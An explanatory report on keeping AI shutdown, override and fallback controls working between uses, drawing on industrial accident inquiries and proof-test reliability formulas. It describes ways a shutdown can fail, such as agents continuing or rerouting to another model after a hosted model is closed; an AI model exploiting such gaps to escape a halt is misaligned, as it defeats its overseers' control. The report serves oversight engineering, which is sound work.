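# Duties to keep AI shutdown, override and fallback controls working between uses

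## What are standby controls, and why do they fail unnoticed?

A standby control is a part of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, that does nothing in normal operation but must act when needed. It may shut the system down, let a person override the system's decisions, or switch the work to a fallback. Engineers call each occasion when someone needs the control a "demand". Demands are rare, and some controls go years between them or have never had one.

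Because standby controls sit idle for long periods, one can break between uses without any sign in the daily running of the system. The question is whether the companies that build and run AI systems must keep these controls working between uses, and what that requires.

### Shutdown, override and fallback

Shutdown means stopping an AI system from running or acting, wholly or in part. A company that sells online access to a language model shuts the model down when it closes the service to every customer. Cutting off a single customer is a partial shutdown.

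In an override, a person replaces or cancels a system's decision while the system keeps running. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the bank's credit model rejected.

A fallback is the earlier model, simpler system or manual procedure that takes over when the AI system stops or fails. If a hospital's triage software goes down and the nurses sort patients with a printed checklist, the fallback is both the checklist and the nurses who still know how to use it.

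*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda, uses "override protocols" for replacing either a harmful output or a whole harmful system. This report counts replacing the system as fallback. An off-switch is also harder to build than it sounds, according to the agenda, because AI systems are often spread over many machines and some tasks cannot simply stop. If a car's driving software stops at speed, for example, something else has to steer. A shutdown may therefore depend on a fallback to reach a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. A chatbot is usually in a safe state once it stops responding, but the car has to be stationary and out of traffic.

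### Why nobody notices

If the login check on an online AI service breaks, customers complain within minutes. The script that shuts down the whole service in an emergency can break without anyone complaining, because nobody is trying to use it at the time.

Reliabilityweb, a trade site for maintenance engineers, gives the standard example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 psi (pounds per square inch) and has a safety valve that opens above 200. If the valve sticks shut, the boiler goes on making steam as before, and the operators have no reason to suspect a fault until the pressure climbs. A fault like this, which stays hidden until the control is tested or needed, is called a dormant failure. It can go unnoticed for so long because it causes an accident only when something else also fails.

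The same product can have some controls that are used often and others that are never used. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, counts four procedures as parts of an off-switch for a hosted model: limiting how fast a user can send requests, suspending a particular customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the platform altogether under catastrophic conditions. A large provider probably carries out the first three in the ordinary course of business, and its staff find the defects as they go. Closing the platform probably gets no such routine use, so a good record at suspending customers is weak evidence that the platform would close.

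Some failures also go unnoticed in systems that are in constant use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a credit model whose applicants gradually change as the firm enters a new market. The model still scores every application on time and in the right format, and every availability monitor stays green, but the scores get steadily worse. The contrast between systems in constant use and standby controls is therefore strongest for failures that stop a system working, and weaker for those that only degrade it. Still, a system in use produces outputs that someone could check, whereas an old credit model kept as a fallback can go stale in the same way without producing any.

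### A hosted model and its shutdown

The following example is used throughout. A developer (the company that builds an AI model) offers its model as a hosted service, which means the model runs on servers in a cloud company's data centres and customers send it requests over the internet. One customer is an insurer, which makes it a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work). The insurer has built agents, which are programs that turn the model's output into actions. The agents run on the insurer's own machines and read claims, write letters and order payments.

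Now suppose the model turns out to be dangerous and has to stop everywhere. A full shutdown has four steps.

The developer closes the service, so the model stops responding. This step is the easy part because, in this example, the model never leaves the data centre and only the agent programs run outside it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down AI systems is technically relatively straightforward while they remain inside data centres, but are unsure whether it is feasible at all once a system has spread widely across personal computers.

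Someone then has to revoke credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. The developer can cancel the keys it issued to the insurer for calling the model, but not the keys the agents use to open the insurer's mail, claims database and payment account, because the insurer or its bank issued those.

The agents already at work also have to stop, and closing the model does not stop them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies stop dangerous machinery, points out that an agent's program keeps running after the model stops responding, and that tool calls it has already issued may still go through. The program may also retry or find another route. If the insurer's engineers set it to switch to a rival company's model whenever the first one fails to answer, which is normally a sensible fallback, closing the service might not even slow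 it down.

Finally, the customers need a backup. The developer might offer an earlier model. The insurer has to judge whether that model is good enough, and whether any of its own staff can still settle a claim by hand.

| Step | Developer | Deployer (the insurer) | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the service | Stops the model answering requests | Stops sending requests | Can switch off the servers if the developer cannot act |
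| Revoke credentials | Cancels the keys that give access to the model | Cancels the agents' keys to mail, databases and payments | Enforces the cancellation of cloud accounts |
| Stop agents at work | Tells deployers to stop them | Ends the programs and cancels queued jobs | Ends any programs that run on rented servers |
| Move to a backup | Offers an earlier model, if it is safe | Switches to that model, another supplier or manual work | Supplies the computing capacity for the earlier model |

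None of the three companies can carry out the whole shutdown alone. Perez reaches the same result with a more detailed breakdown, listing six places where one could halt a running agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. No single halt stops everything, and none can recall a letter already sent or a payment already made.

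The order of the steps matters too. If the insurer cancels the payment key before the agents have withdrawn their queued payments, the agents can no longer withdraw them, but if it waits, more money may go out. Somebody has to work out the right order beforehand, and that order changes whenever the agents change.

### How a control fails while it stands idle

Wear is the oldest cause of these failures. Valves stick and batteries lose charge. Software does not physically wear out, so in the hosted-model example wear is mostly a problem for the cloud host, which runs the physical equipment behind the "switch", such as circuit breakers and backup power.

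For AI systems, changes in the surrounding software are likely to matter more. Suppose the insurer writes a script in January that cuts its agents off from the payment system, and in March its engineers add a second payment tool. The script still does everything it did in January, but it no longer stops the payments, because the agents can use the new tool. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which derives safety requirements for AI from the ways a whole system can go wrong, includes the requirement that a deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent rollback or emergency shutdown "at any point during operation". Because the requirement applies throughout operation, a check on launch day would not satisfy it.

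Good security practice favours credentials that expire after a fixed period. Staff renew the ones they use every day because their work stops if they don't, but no one's work stops when the credentials for an emergency account expire.

When people leave, they can take with them the knowledge of which script to run first, or the only authorisation to run it. Even without departures, dangerously few people may be able to use a control. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. Until a recent overhaul, only a handful of people could use the company's emergency pathways around this problem, and those pathways reached only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services and, on April 7,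 2026, held a drill (a rehearsal that tests people and procedures as well as equipment) with more than 200 staff.

Testing can itself disable a control. To try out the closing script without closing the real service, the developer's engineers point it at a dummy copy. The script works, and they record a pass but forget to point it back. The records now show a successful test, but the script would no longer close the real service.

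False alarms can also lead people to disable a control. Suppose an automatic cut-off suspends the insurer's agents whenever payments look suspicious, and in its first month it halts a series of legitimate batches. Someone switches it off until the vendor can fix it. At first this is an impairment, a period in which a control is known to be out of service. It becomes a dormant failure when the people who know move on to other work and the dashboard still lists the cut-off as installed.

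Other controls never worked in the situation where they were eventually needed. Cloudflare (2025) described an example after its outage on December 5 of that year. Its engineers wanted to turn off an internal testing tool, so they used a kill switch built for quickly disabling misbehaving traffic rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch before, but never on a rule of the type "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code tried to read the rule's missing results and crashed. For roughly 25 minutes, the outage affected websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the HTTP traffic on Cloudflare's network. The error had been in the code for many years.

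That kill switch had an operating record, but it lacked test coverage, the share of possible dormant failures that a given test would reveal. Every earlier use had exercised the same paths, and none had exercised this one. A proof test, which is a periodic test meant to reveal dormant failures, has to cover the paths that routine use misses.

### Five duties that are easy to confuse

People who say that an AI system "must have a kill switch" may mean any of five duties: to have the control, to keep it working, to test it, to repair it or report the fault when it fails, and to use it when needed. This report covers the middle three. Two events in 2026 show how these differ from the duties to have a control and to use it.

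In June the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its control for withdrawing a model entirely worked, but it had no control for barring only foreign nationals, and maintaining its existing controls would not have supplied one.

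In the other event, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area transit station in February, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Aviation has a less extreme version of the same problem. The rules require pilots to break off unstable landing approaches, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Better maintenance of the button or the aircraft would not have prevented these failures.

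It is also possible to meet one of the duties in between without meeting the others. The developer might test its closing script every month, find it broken each time and do nothing. The cloud host might replace its breakers on schedule but never trip them, so they may well work, but nobody knows. People disagree about how strict the duty to repair should be. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* takes the strict view that once something prevents safe rollback or shutdown, operators must restore that ability before the AI system may continue with any safety-relevant action. A softer rule would let the system keep running for a limited time under closer watch. The strict rule is easy to follow for a chatbot but much harder for a system that a hospital depends on, because stopping that system has its own dangers.

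Reporting may be the most important of these duties in the hosted-model example. If the insurer discovers that its script no longer stops the payments, it has also found a flaw in the developer's plan for a full shutdown, and the developer cannot know about it unless the insurer reports it.

Even careful proposals blur these distinctions. Perez argues for a duty to "maintain the capacity to stop" at each place where someone could halt an agentic system, and supports it with an analysis of 1,213 recorded AI incidents. In incidents where the harm was physical or the system agentic, and a stop was possible but absent, the technical capacity was usually what was missing. This is good evidence that someone should have had a control, but weaker evidence about maintenance, since the capacity may never have been built, rather than having stopped working unnoticed.

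## What have accidents shown about neglected standby controls?

Inquiries into accidents in older industries give better evidence about maintenance than records of AI incidents, because investigators could take the failed control apart, read its maintenance logs and question the people who last worked on it. The six cases here come from nuclear power, fuel storage, offshore drilling and stock trading. Several had more than one cause.

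| Accident | Standby control | Hidden fault | Why it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Emergency water supply to the steam generators | Two closed valves | Staff apparently closed them for a test and did not reopen them |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Switch that stops a tank from overfilling | Test lever not locked in place | The maker had not explained the lock |
| Salem, 1983 | Breakers that shut the reactor down | Worn, sticking latches | Maintenance was poor, and a manual shutdown masked the first failure |
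| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Automatic system that closes the well | Wiring faults in both control units and a dead battery | Tests covered the device only as a whole |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Counter that ends an order, and a return to the old software | Counter disconnected from old code | Nobody retested the old code |
| Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2020 | Automatic switch to a backup disk device | Setting that prevented the switch | Engineers relied on a faulty manual |

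These six cases are a biased sample because they were all chosen for ending badly or nearly doing so, and public inquiries aren't held when a safety valve opens as it should. The cases can show how standby controls fail but not how often, which would require also counting the times such controls worked. Inquiries add another bias, since investigators who take a device apart after a disaster may find faults that made little difference to it. This probably happened after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon.

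### Tests that left the control disabled

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, steam generators carried heat away from the Unit 2 reactor. The pumps that fed them water stopped at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979. The plant's emergency pumps started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two lines from the pumps.

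The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island investigated why the valves were closed. Staff had tested the emergency pumps two days before the accident, and the test procedure required them to close both valves and then reopen them. Most likely someone forgot to reopen them, but the commission could not establish this, and staff may have closed the valves by mistake after the test. If someone did forget, the test meant to confirm that the emergency supply was ready had left it out of service for about two days.

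Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hung over one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They discovered the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them.

The commission judged that those eight minutes did not significantly affect the outcome, although they added to the confusion in the control room. Part of the core melted mainly because a different valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the operators, who believed the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply. The case is therefore good evidence that a test can disable a control, but weak evidence about how much harm that does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later fined the company that ran the plant $155,000.

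At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, a part that was there to make testing possible disabled a safety switch. On the night of Saturday, December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes two controls on the level in the tank. Employees watched a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to stop the flow automatically if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work. Petrol spilled from the top of the tank, and early on Sunday the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

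The depot built its tanks in the early 1980s with high-level switches that nobody could test, and added a pull cord for testing only later. Tank 912 then received a newer kind of switch with a lever. A technician could move the lever to imitate a full tank, check that the alarm and the shut-off responded, and then put the lever back and padlock it. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) explains that the padlock was meant to keep the lever from falling or staying in the wrong position after a test. With the lever in the wrong position, the switch could not respond to a rising level.

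Tank 912's switch had no padlock, and without one a switch can pass its test in the morning and be useless by the afternoon. Adding the test lever was still sensible, because the depot could not have known whether a switch worked if it had no way to test it. But the lever also created a new way for the switch to fail, and the only protection against that was a technician who remembered the padlock and knew what it was for.

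### Maintenance without the maker's knowledge

The technicians did not know what the padlock on the switch was for. According to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*, a review of the human causes of the accident, the switch's supplier did not explain the padlock's importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator. Padlocks usually prevent tampering, so this one could easily have looked optional on a guarded site. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that the company that installed and maintained the switch also did not understand why its modes of operation mattered, or that its design was unsuitable as independent protection against overfilling.

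Better instructions from the maker might not have been enough, because the depot's managers missed much that their own staff could have told them. IChemE, the British-based institution for chemical engineers, lists some of the warning signs. Tanks had run for months without working high-level switches. The new type of switch had been introduced without anyone assessing the change. Maintenance tests showed that it worked, but the operating staff disagreed, and staff had stopped logging the regular faults. A recent evaluation of the maintenance contractor had looked at whether its workers wore the right protective equipment, and the contractor had scored well.

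The gauge made this neglect more dangerous because it had stuck from time to time since the tank's service in August 2005. The Joint Research Centre found that the operators had resorted to alarm clocks to time the filling. Petrol should never reach the switch as long as the gauge works and someone watches it. Once the gauge became unreliable, the chance that the switch would be needed was no longer remote, and the depot increasingly depended on a standby control that its staff did not trust.

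Courts convicted five companies over the explosion and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, and Motherwell Control Systems 2003, which installed and maintained it, were fined only £1,000 each. The companies that ran the depot and the pipelines paid nearly all of the money.

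The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a similar problem with knowledge, though there both sides were at fault. In a reactor like Salem's, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Two large switches called trip breakers shut the reactor down by cutting power to the magnets, which lets the rods fall. Opening either breaker is enough. Twice in February 1983, an automatic signal failed to open either one.

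On February 22, the operators of Unit 1 shut the reactor down by hand during a routine startup. The automatic signal had failed, but the staff who reviewed the event concentrated on why a manual shutdown had been necessary. The NRC later recounted that they did not discover that neither breaker had responded. On February 25, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid signal, but both breakers again stayed closed until an operator shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later.

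Pressing the button worked because it also operated a second release mechanism inside each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. On February 22, this protected the plant but also hid the fault. Automatic shutdown is itself a standby control, and the fact that the reactor stopped was no evidence that the automatic route worked. In effect, the plant's most important safety equipment had failed a test, and nobody noticed before the plant restarted the reactor.

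The fault was in the undervoltage attachment, a latch that should release the breaker when its electrical supply is cut off. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of this part. Wear builds up gradually, so the latches had probably been getting worse for some time, although nobody can say when they would first have stuck. What Is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, a secondary account that draws on NRC training material, traces the wear to the lack of an adequate preventive maintenance programme, the plant's insufficient attention to information from the vendor, and the vendor's poor work in supplying and checking that information.

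Having two breakers did not help, because the same neglect had affected both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A task force's report on the lessons of Salem blamed poor maintenance and management, yet its main remedy was to add a second shutdown system of a different design to reactors like Salem's. Responding to the report at an NRC meeting, W. Kerr asked how that remedy matched the problem. A different design would at least not have the same latch, but a plant that neglects two breakers may well neglect a third device too, leaving it with one more standby control in unknown condition.

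### Tests under the wrong conditions

A control can also pass every test and still be faulty, if the tests differ from a real emergency in a way that hides the fault. The best-known example is the blowout preventer of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a stack of valves on top of the Macondo well on the floor of the Gulf of Mexico. As a last resort, a pair of blades could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. If an explosion cut the rig's connections to the preventer, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blades. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone, using its own batteries.

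The Deepwater Horizon's well blew out on April 20, 2010, and the explosion killed 11 people. Investigators for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found faults in both of the blowout preventer's control pods. The blue pod had disconnected wires and a drained battery. The yellow pod had a miswired solenoid, an electrically operated valve that helps close the preventer's blades. *Board* (Borenstein, 2014), an Associated Press report on the findings, added that nobody had tested the preventer properly and that many other rigs were still at risk.

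The way the preventer was tested explains fairly clearly why these faults escaped notice. Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills* cites a board investigator who said that the well's owner and the rig's operator had tested the device as a whole instead of testing its individual safety systems, which would probably have revealed both the wiring and battery faults. When either of two pods can do a job, a test of the whole device succeeds as long as one of them works. And while the rig's own power is connected, the test does not depend on the deadman's batteries. Wiring errors come from assembly or repair, so these two must have been there since someone last worked on the parts, and no test since then had led anyone to correct them.

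A developer could make the same mistake with a hosted model. If it tests its shutdown script only when the cloud host's login service is available, it won't find out whether the script works during an outage.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's engineers concluded in *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) that the blowout preventer's deadman did activate in response to the accident. Its yellow pod seems to have worked by luck. A wiring error had set the two coils in the pod's solenoid against each other, and a weak battery probably disabled one coil and left the other free to work. The well stayed open because the drill pipe had buckled inside the preventer in a way that the industry did not understand, as the board explained in *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014). The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion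 that a dead battery caused the worst oil spill in US history.

Properly maintained pods might therefore not have sealed the well either. The faults still matter, because a safety device that works only when two defects cancel each other out is not in acceptable condition. BP, which owned most of the well, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4 billion, but that penalty was for the blowout as a whole, so it does not show how much the neglect of the preventer mattered.

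### Controls that nobody had tried

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of software that it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the software was a function called Power Peg. It was part of Knight's router, a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

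Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The move left the function with no working way to stop, and the fault lay dormant for seven years.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old signal for starting Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the signal reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no indication that it had finished. The router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

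The SEC found that, before trading began that morning, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 automated emails pointing to an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The firm also had no ready way to stop trading. Its tool for monitoring financial risk was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not halt trading, according to Quimbee's legal summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. An automatic halt was therefore missing rather than neglected. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to such an incident, and its technical staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading.

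Their attempt at a fallback made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which would normally have been a reasonable way to return to a known state. But the old code on those servers also contained Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the signal that started it. All eight servers could now malfunction in the same way. The earlier version had been safe only with the orders that Knight used to send it. The insurer in the hosted-model example might face a milder form of this problem if it rewrote its agents' instructions for a new model and later had to return to the old one, which might not follow the rewritten instructions correctly.

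Knight paid the SEC $12 million in the regulator's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight's trading loss was almost forty times as large, so the fine can hardly have been other firms' main reason to check their own systems.

Unlike Knight, the Tokyo Stock Exchange had a fallback in place. Its trading system, arrowhead, stored shared data on a pair of disk devices, and if the first failed, the second was supposed to take over within 30 seconds. At 7:04 a.m. on October 1, 2020, the system began to report trouble reaching the first device because a memory module had failed, according to the exchange's *Report on the Cash Equity Trading System Failure on Oct. 1* (2020). The second device did not take over, and trading in Tokyo stopped for the whole day.

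The automatic switch failed because of a setting. FTF News' *Why Did the Tokyo Stock Exchange Halt Trading* quotes the exchange's explanation that it chose the setting with Fujitsu, which built the system, by consulting Fujitsu's product manual. According to the manual, the switch would work with that setting. Four days after the outage, the exchange announced in *The Cause of the Recent Failure in arrowhead and Measures Implemented* (2020) that the switch did not work with that setting for this kind of failure.

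The version of arrowhead then in use had been running since November 2019, so the fault was at least eleven months old. The exchange had checked the setting against the manual during development, but the manual was wrong, so the check could not catch the error. Simulating a failed memory module on the system as configured would have exposed the fault, but evidently nobody had done this and acted on the result. Tokyo also resembles Buncefield and Salem in that the people who depended on the control had poor information from its maker.

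After the fallback failed, staff had to cut the connections to the brokers shortly before the market was due to open. The Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020) later acknowledged that it had had no contingency plan for halting trading if the disk devices became unavailable. It also had no rule for resuming trading after a halt caused by a system failure. Without one, it could not simply repair the devices and reopen, because brokers had already sent in orders and would have needed to know what would happen to them. This helps to explain why a fault in one memory module closed the market for a day. A committee set up by the exchange's parent company, Japan Exchange Group, recommended stronger internal arrangements for emergencies, among other measures.

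The exchange's president, Koichiro Miyahara, said at a press conference that the exchange, as the operator of the market, bore all the responsibility and that Fujitsu was "merely a vendor", Blocks and Files reported. He resigned at the end of November, and FX News Group's *JPX Director resigns, execs accept pay cuts following recent system failure* (2020) records that another senior executive, Akira Kiyota, took a 50 per cent pay cut. At Buncefield, by contrast, the company that had failed to explain its switch to the people using it was convicted of a crime.

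## How likely is an unused control to work when needed?

Reliability engineers estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a standby control does not work when needed. Accident inquiries can't show how often such failures happen. For physical equipment, engineers can make a first estimate using only how often the control breaks while idle and how often someone tests it, but software needs a different calculation.

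### The standard formula

Suppose a control breaks at a constant average rate λ (lambda), and each fault stays hidden until the next proof test. Tests take place every T hours. Assume for now that each test finds every fault, takes no time and leaves the control as good as new.

Just after a test, the control works. After t hours, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and returns to zero at the next test. An emergency can come at any point along that line, so on average it meets the halfway value:

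**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2**

Lundteigen and Rausand derive this formula and many of its extensions in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety systems.

Suppose a control breaks 5 times per million hours, or about once in 23 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the formula gives a 2.2 per cent chance that the control is broken when needed. With monthly tests, T is 730 hours and the chance is 0.18 per cent. The control breaks just as often in both cases, but with monthly tests it doesn't stay broken for as long. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken reaches 35 per cent after ten years.

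On the day before a yearly test, the chance that the control is broken is 4.4 per cent, twice the average. A control that fails the test has been broken for about six months on average.

Most tests will find no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with a rate of 2 failures per million hours, tested once a year, will pass about 56 tests before it first fails one. Someone responsible for a single such component could test it for a whole career without finding a fault, and might reasonably question the need for the tests. Staff at an installation with 25 of these components should expect a failed test about every second year.

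Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process industries such as chemicals, use this average to assign controls grades called safety integrity levels. Dan and Liu (2024) describe this average as the measure both standards recommend. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the example control, assuming perfect tests.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Longest test interval for the example control |
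|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 5.5 months |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 17 days |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 40 hours |

The example control is at level 1 with yearly tests and level 2 with monthly ones. A company can't claim a level from this number alone, because the standards also have requirements for how engineers design and manage the control. The levels in the table are for controls that are needed no more than about once a year.

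The value of a given level of reliability depends on how often the control is needed. If a developer has to close its hosted model in an emergency once in ten years, and its closing script has a 2.2 per cent chance of failing, it will face an emergency with a broken script about once in 460 years. If emergencies come every year, this will happen about once in 46 years. The sticking gauge at Buncefield made demands more frequent in this way.

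### Tests that miss some faults

Real tests don't find everything. Suppose a yearly test has 80 per cent coverage, and the remaining faults come to light only when the company replaces the control after ten years. Each group of faults then has its own interval:

0.8 × λ × (1 year)/2 + 0.2 × λ × (10 years)/2 = 1.75% + 4.38% ≈ 6.1%

The missed faults are a fifth of the total but contribute more than two-thirds of the risk because they last so long. The table shows how coverage and frequency interact.

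| Test coverage | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 0.18% |
| 95% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 4.5% |

A yearly test that can detect 95 per cent of faults is better than a monthly test that can detect 80 per cent. With 80 per cent coverage, even continuous testing could not bring the chance of failure when needed below about 4.4 per cent. On the Deepwater Horizon, testing the blowout preventer as a whole more often would probably still not have revealed the drained battery.

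The coverage figure is the weak point of this calculation. Engineers can list possible faults and check which ones a test would reveal, but the list won't include faults that nobody has thought of. An estimate of 80 per cent may therefore be too high.

### Why a second control helps less than expected

An obvious remedy is to install two controls, either of which can do the job. If they fail independently and technicians test both at the same time, the average chance that both are broken is (λT)²/3. For the example control with yearly tests, that is 0.064 per cent, about 34 times better than one control alone. (It is a little worse than the square of 2.2 per cent because both controls are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the test.)

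But identical controls are open to common-mode failures like the one at Salem, which engineers also call common-cause failures. The simplest way to include them is to assume that some fraction β (beta) of all failures disables both controls at once. The pair then behaves like two independent controls plus a third, imaginary component that can disable both:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 10 per cent, the result is 0.27 per cent. The second control makes the system 8 times less likely to fail, instead of 34 times, and shared failures account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk. A third identical control would only reduce the figure to about 0.22 per cent. Past that point, the company would do better to look for what the controls have in common, such as a power supply or a maintenance contractor.

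It can also make the controls more likely to work without scheduling more tests. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend staggered testing, which means testing each control at the same interval but at different times. Suppose technicians test the two example controls six months apart and, whenever one fails, immediately check the other. A shared failure then lasts three months on average instead of six, and the figure for the pair falls from 0.27 to about 0.14 per cent.

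### When testing costs protection

Testing has a price if the control is out of service while it happens. If each test takes τ (tau) hours, the control is unavailable for a fraction τ/T of the time, and the total becomes:

λT/2 + τ/T

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best interval of T = √(2τ/λ). For the example control and a two-hour test, that is √800,000, or about 894 hours (37 days).

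| Test interval | Undetected faults | Out of service for tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.01% | 8.33% | 8.3% |
| Weekly | 0.04% | 1.19% | 1.2% |
| 894 hours | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.45% |
| Yearly | 2.19% | 0.02% | 2.2% |

The test interval can be approximate, which helps because λ is rarely known precisely. Doubling or halving the best interval increases the total time the control is unavailable by only a quarter. Shortening the test helps more than refining the interval. If the two-hour test took half an hour, the best interval and the total unavailable time would both be halved.

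Some operators can avoid this drawback altogether by stopping the main system during the test. The insurer in the hosted-model example could probably suspend its agents for two hours while its engineers test the payment cut-off. A hospital may be unable to stop its main system for a test.

The formula also leaves out mistakes by the people doing the test. A test can leave the control disabled until the next one, as may have happened at Three Mile Island. If one test in a hundred does this, the probability of failure rises by about one percentage point, whatever the interval, because more frequent tests cause more of these mistakes but also correct them sooner. For the example control, that increase is more than twice the formula's total at the best interval. Having a second person confirm that the control is back in service may therefore reduce the probability of failure more than any change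 to the test schedule.

Repairs can reduce protection even more than tests do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of controls that each fail once per million hours on average, are tested yearly and take a month to repair. If technicians take both out of service to repair one, the pair has about a 0.15 per cent chance of being out for repair when needed, but only a 0.0026 per cent chance of having failed undetected. Keeping the working control in service during the repair avoids most of this loss of protection.

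### Why software does not fit the formula

A shutdown script usually breaks because something around it changes, as when the insurer added its second payment tool. The number of changes is therefore a better measure than hours for this kind of failure.

Suppose each change to the surrounding software has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the shutdown path. After 500 changes without a test, the chance that the path still works is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and a company would have to estimate its own.

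The illustration shows why a fixed testing interval can mislead. Two companies could both truthfully tell a regulator that they test their shutdown control every month. If one makes 500 changes a year, it makes about 42 between tests, and the control's average probability of failure is about 2 per cent. If the other makes 500 changes a week, it makes more than 2,000 between tests, and the average is about 59 per cent.

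Testing on a fixed schedule is useful even if a company also tests after changes, because it can catch changes that engineers didn't know about or didn't recognise as affecting the shutdown path. Most changes can't affect that path, so a company could save effort by testing only after the ones that might, but it would then rely on its engineers to recognise them. Knight Capital's programmers failed to retest Power Peg after one such change, and the insurer's bank may change its payment system without telling anyone at the developer.

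Some software faults do occur on a set date. Suppose the key to an emergency account expires after 90 days, and someone renews it only at the yearly test. The account works at every test but is unusable for 275 days of each year (75 per cent of the time). Anyone could predict this outage from the key's expiry date, but not from a failure rate.

Other faults, like the error behind Cloudflare's outage, stay in the code for years without getting worse. For these faults, the probability of failure on demand is the probability that an emergency requires a code path nobody has tried.

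Duplicating a control gives little protection against any of these faults. Two identical scripts on different servers protect against the failure of one server, but a change that breaks one script will normally break the other. For software faults, β is therefore close to 100 per cent.

### What a run of passed tests proves

If λ or the effect of a change is too hard to estimate, a company might instead count its successful tests. This works, but it takes far more tests than most people expect.

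A control that fails on 1 per cent of demands has a 0.99^n chance of passing n tests in a row, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. A company therefore needs 299 consecutive passes to claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure is below 1 per cent. With monthly tests, this takes almost 25 years.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Passes needed with no failures |
|---|---|
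| Fails on fewer than 10% of demands | 29 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 |

To claim that a control fails on fewer than 1 per cent of demands, an operator needs 299 tests with no failures, or 473 tests if one fails. A year of monthly tests with no failures supports only the claim that the control fails on fewer than about 22 per cent of demands.

A developer could run its closing script 299 times in an afternoon against a test copy of the service, but the mathematics holds only if each test is a fresh sample of the conditions in a real emergency. If every run starts from the same conditions, the script will do the same thing each time, and the last 298 runs will add almost nothing to the first. The tests need to vary as emergencies do, for example in how busy the service is and which other systems have failed.

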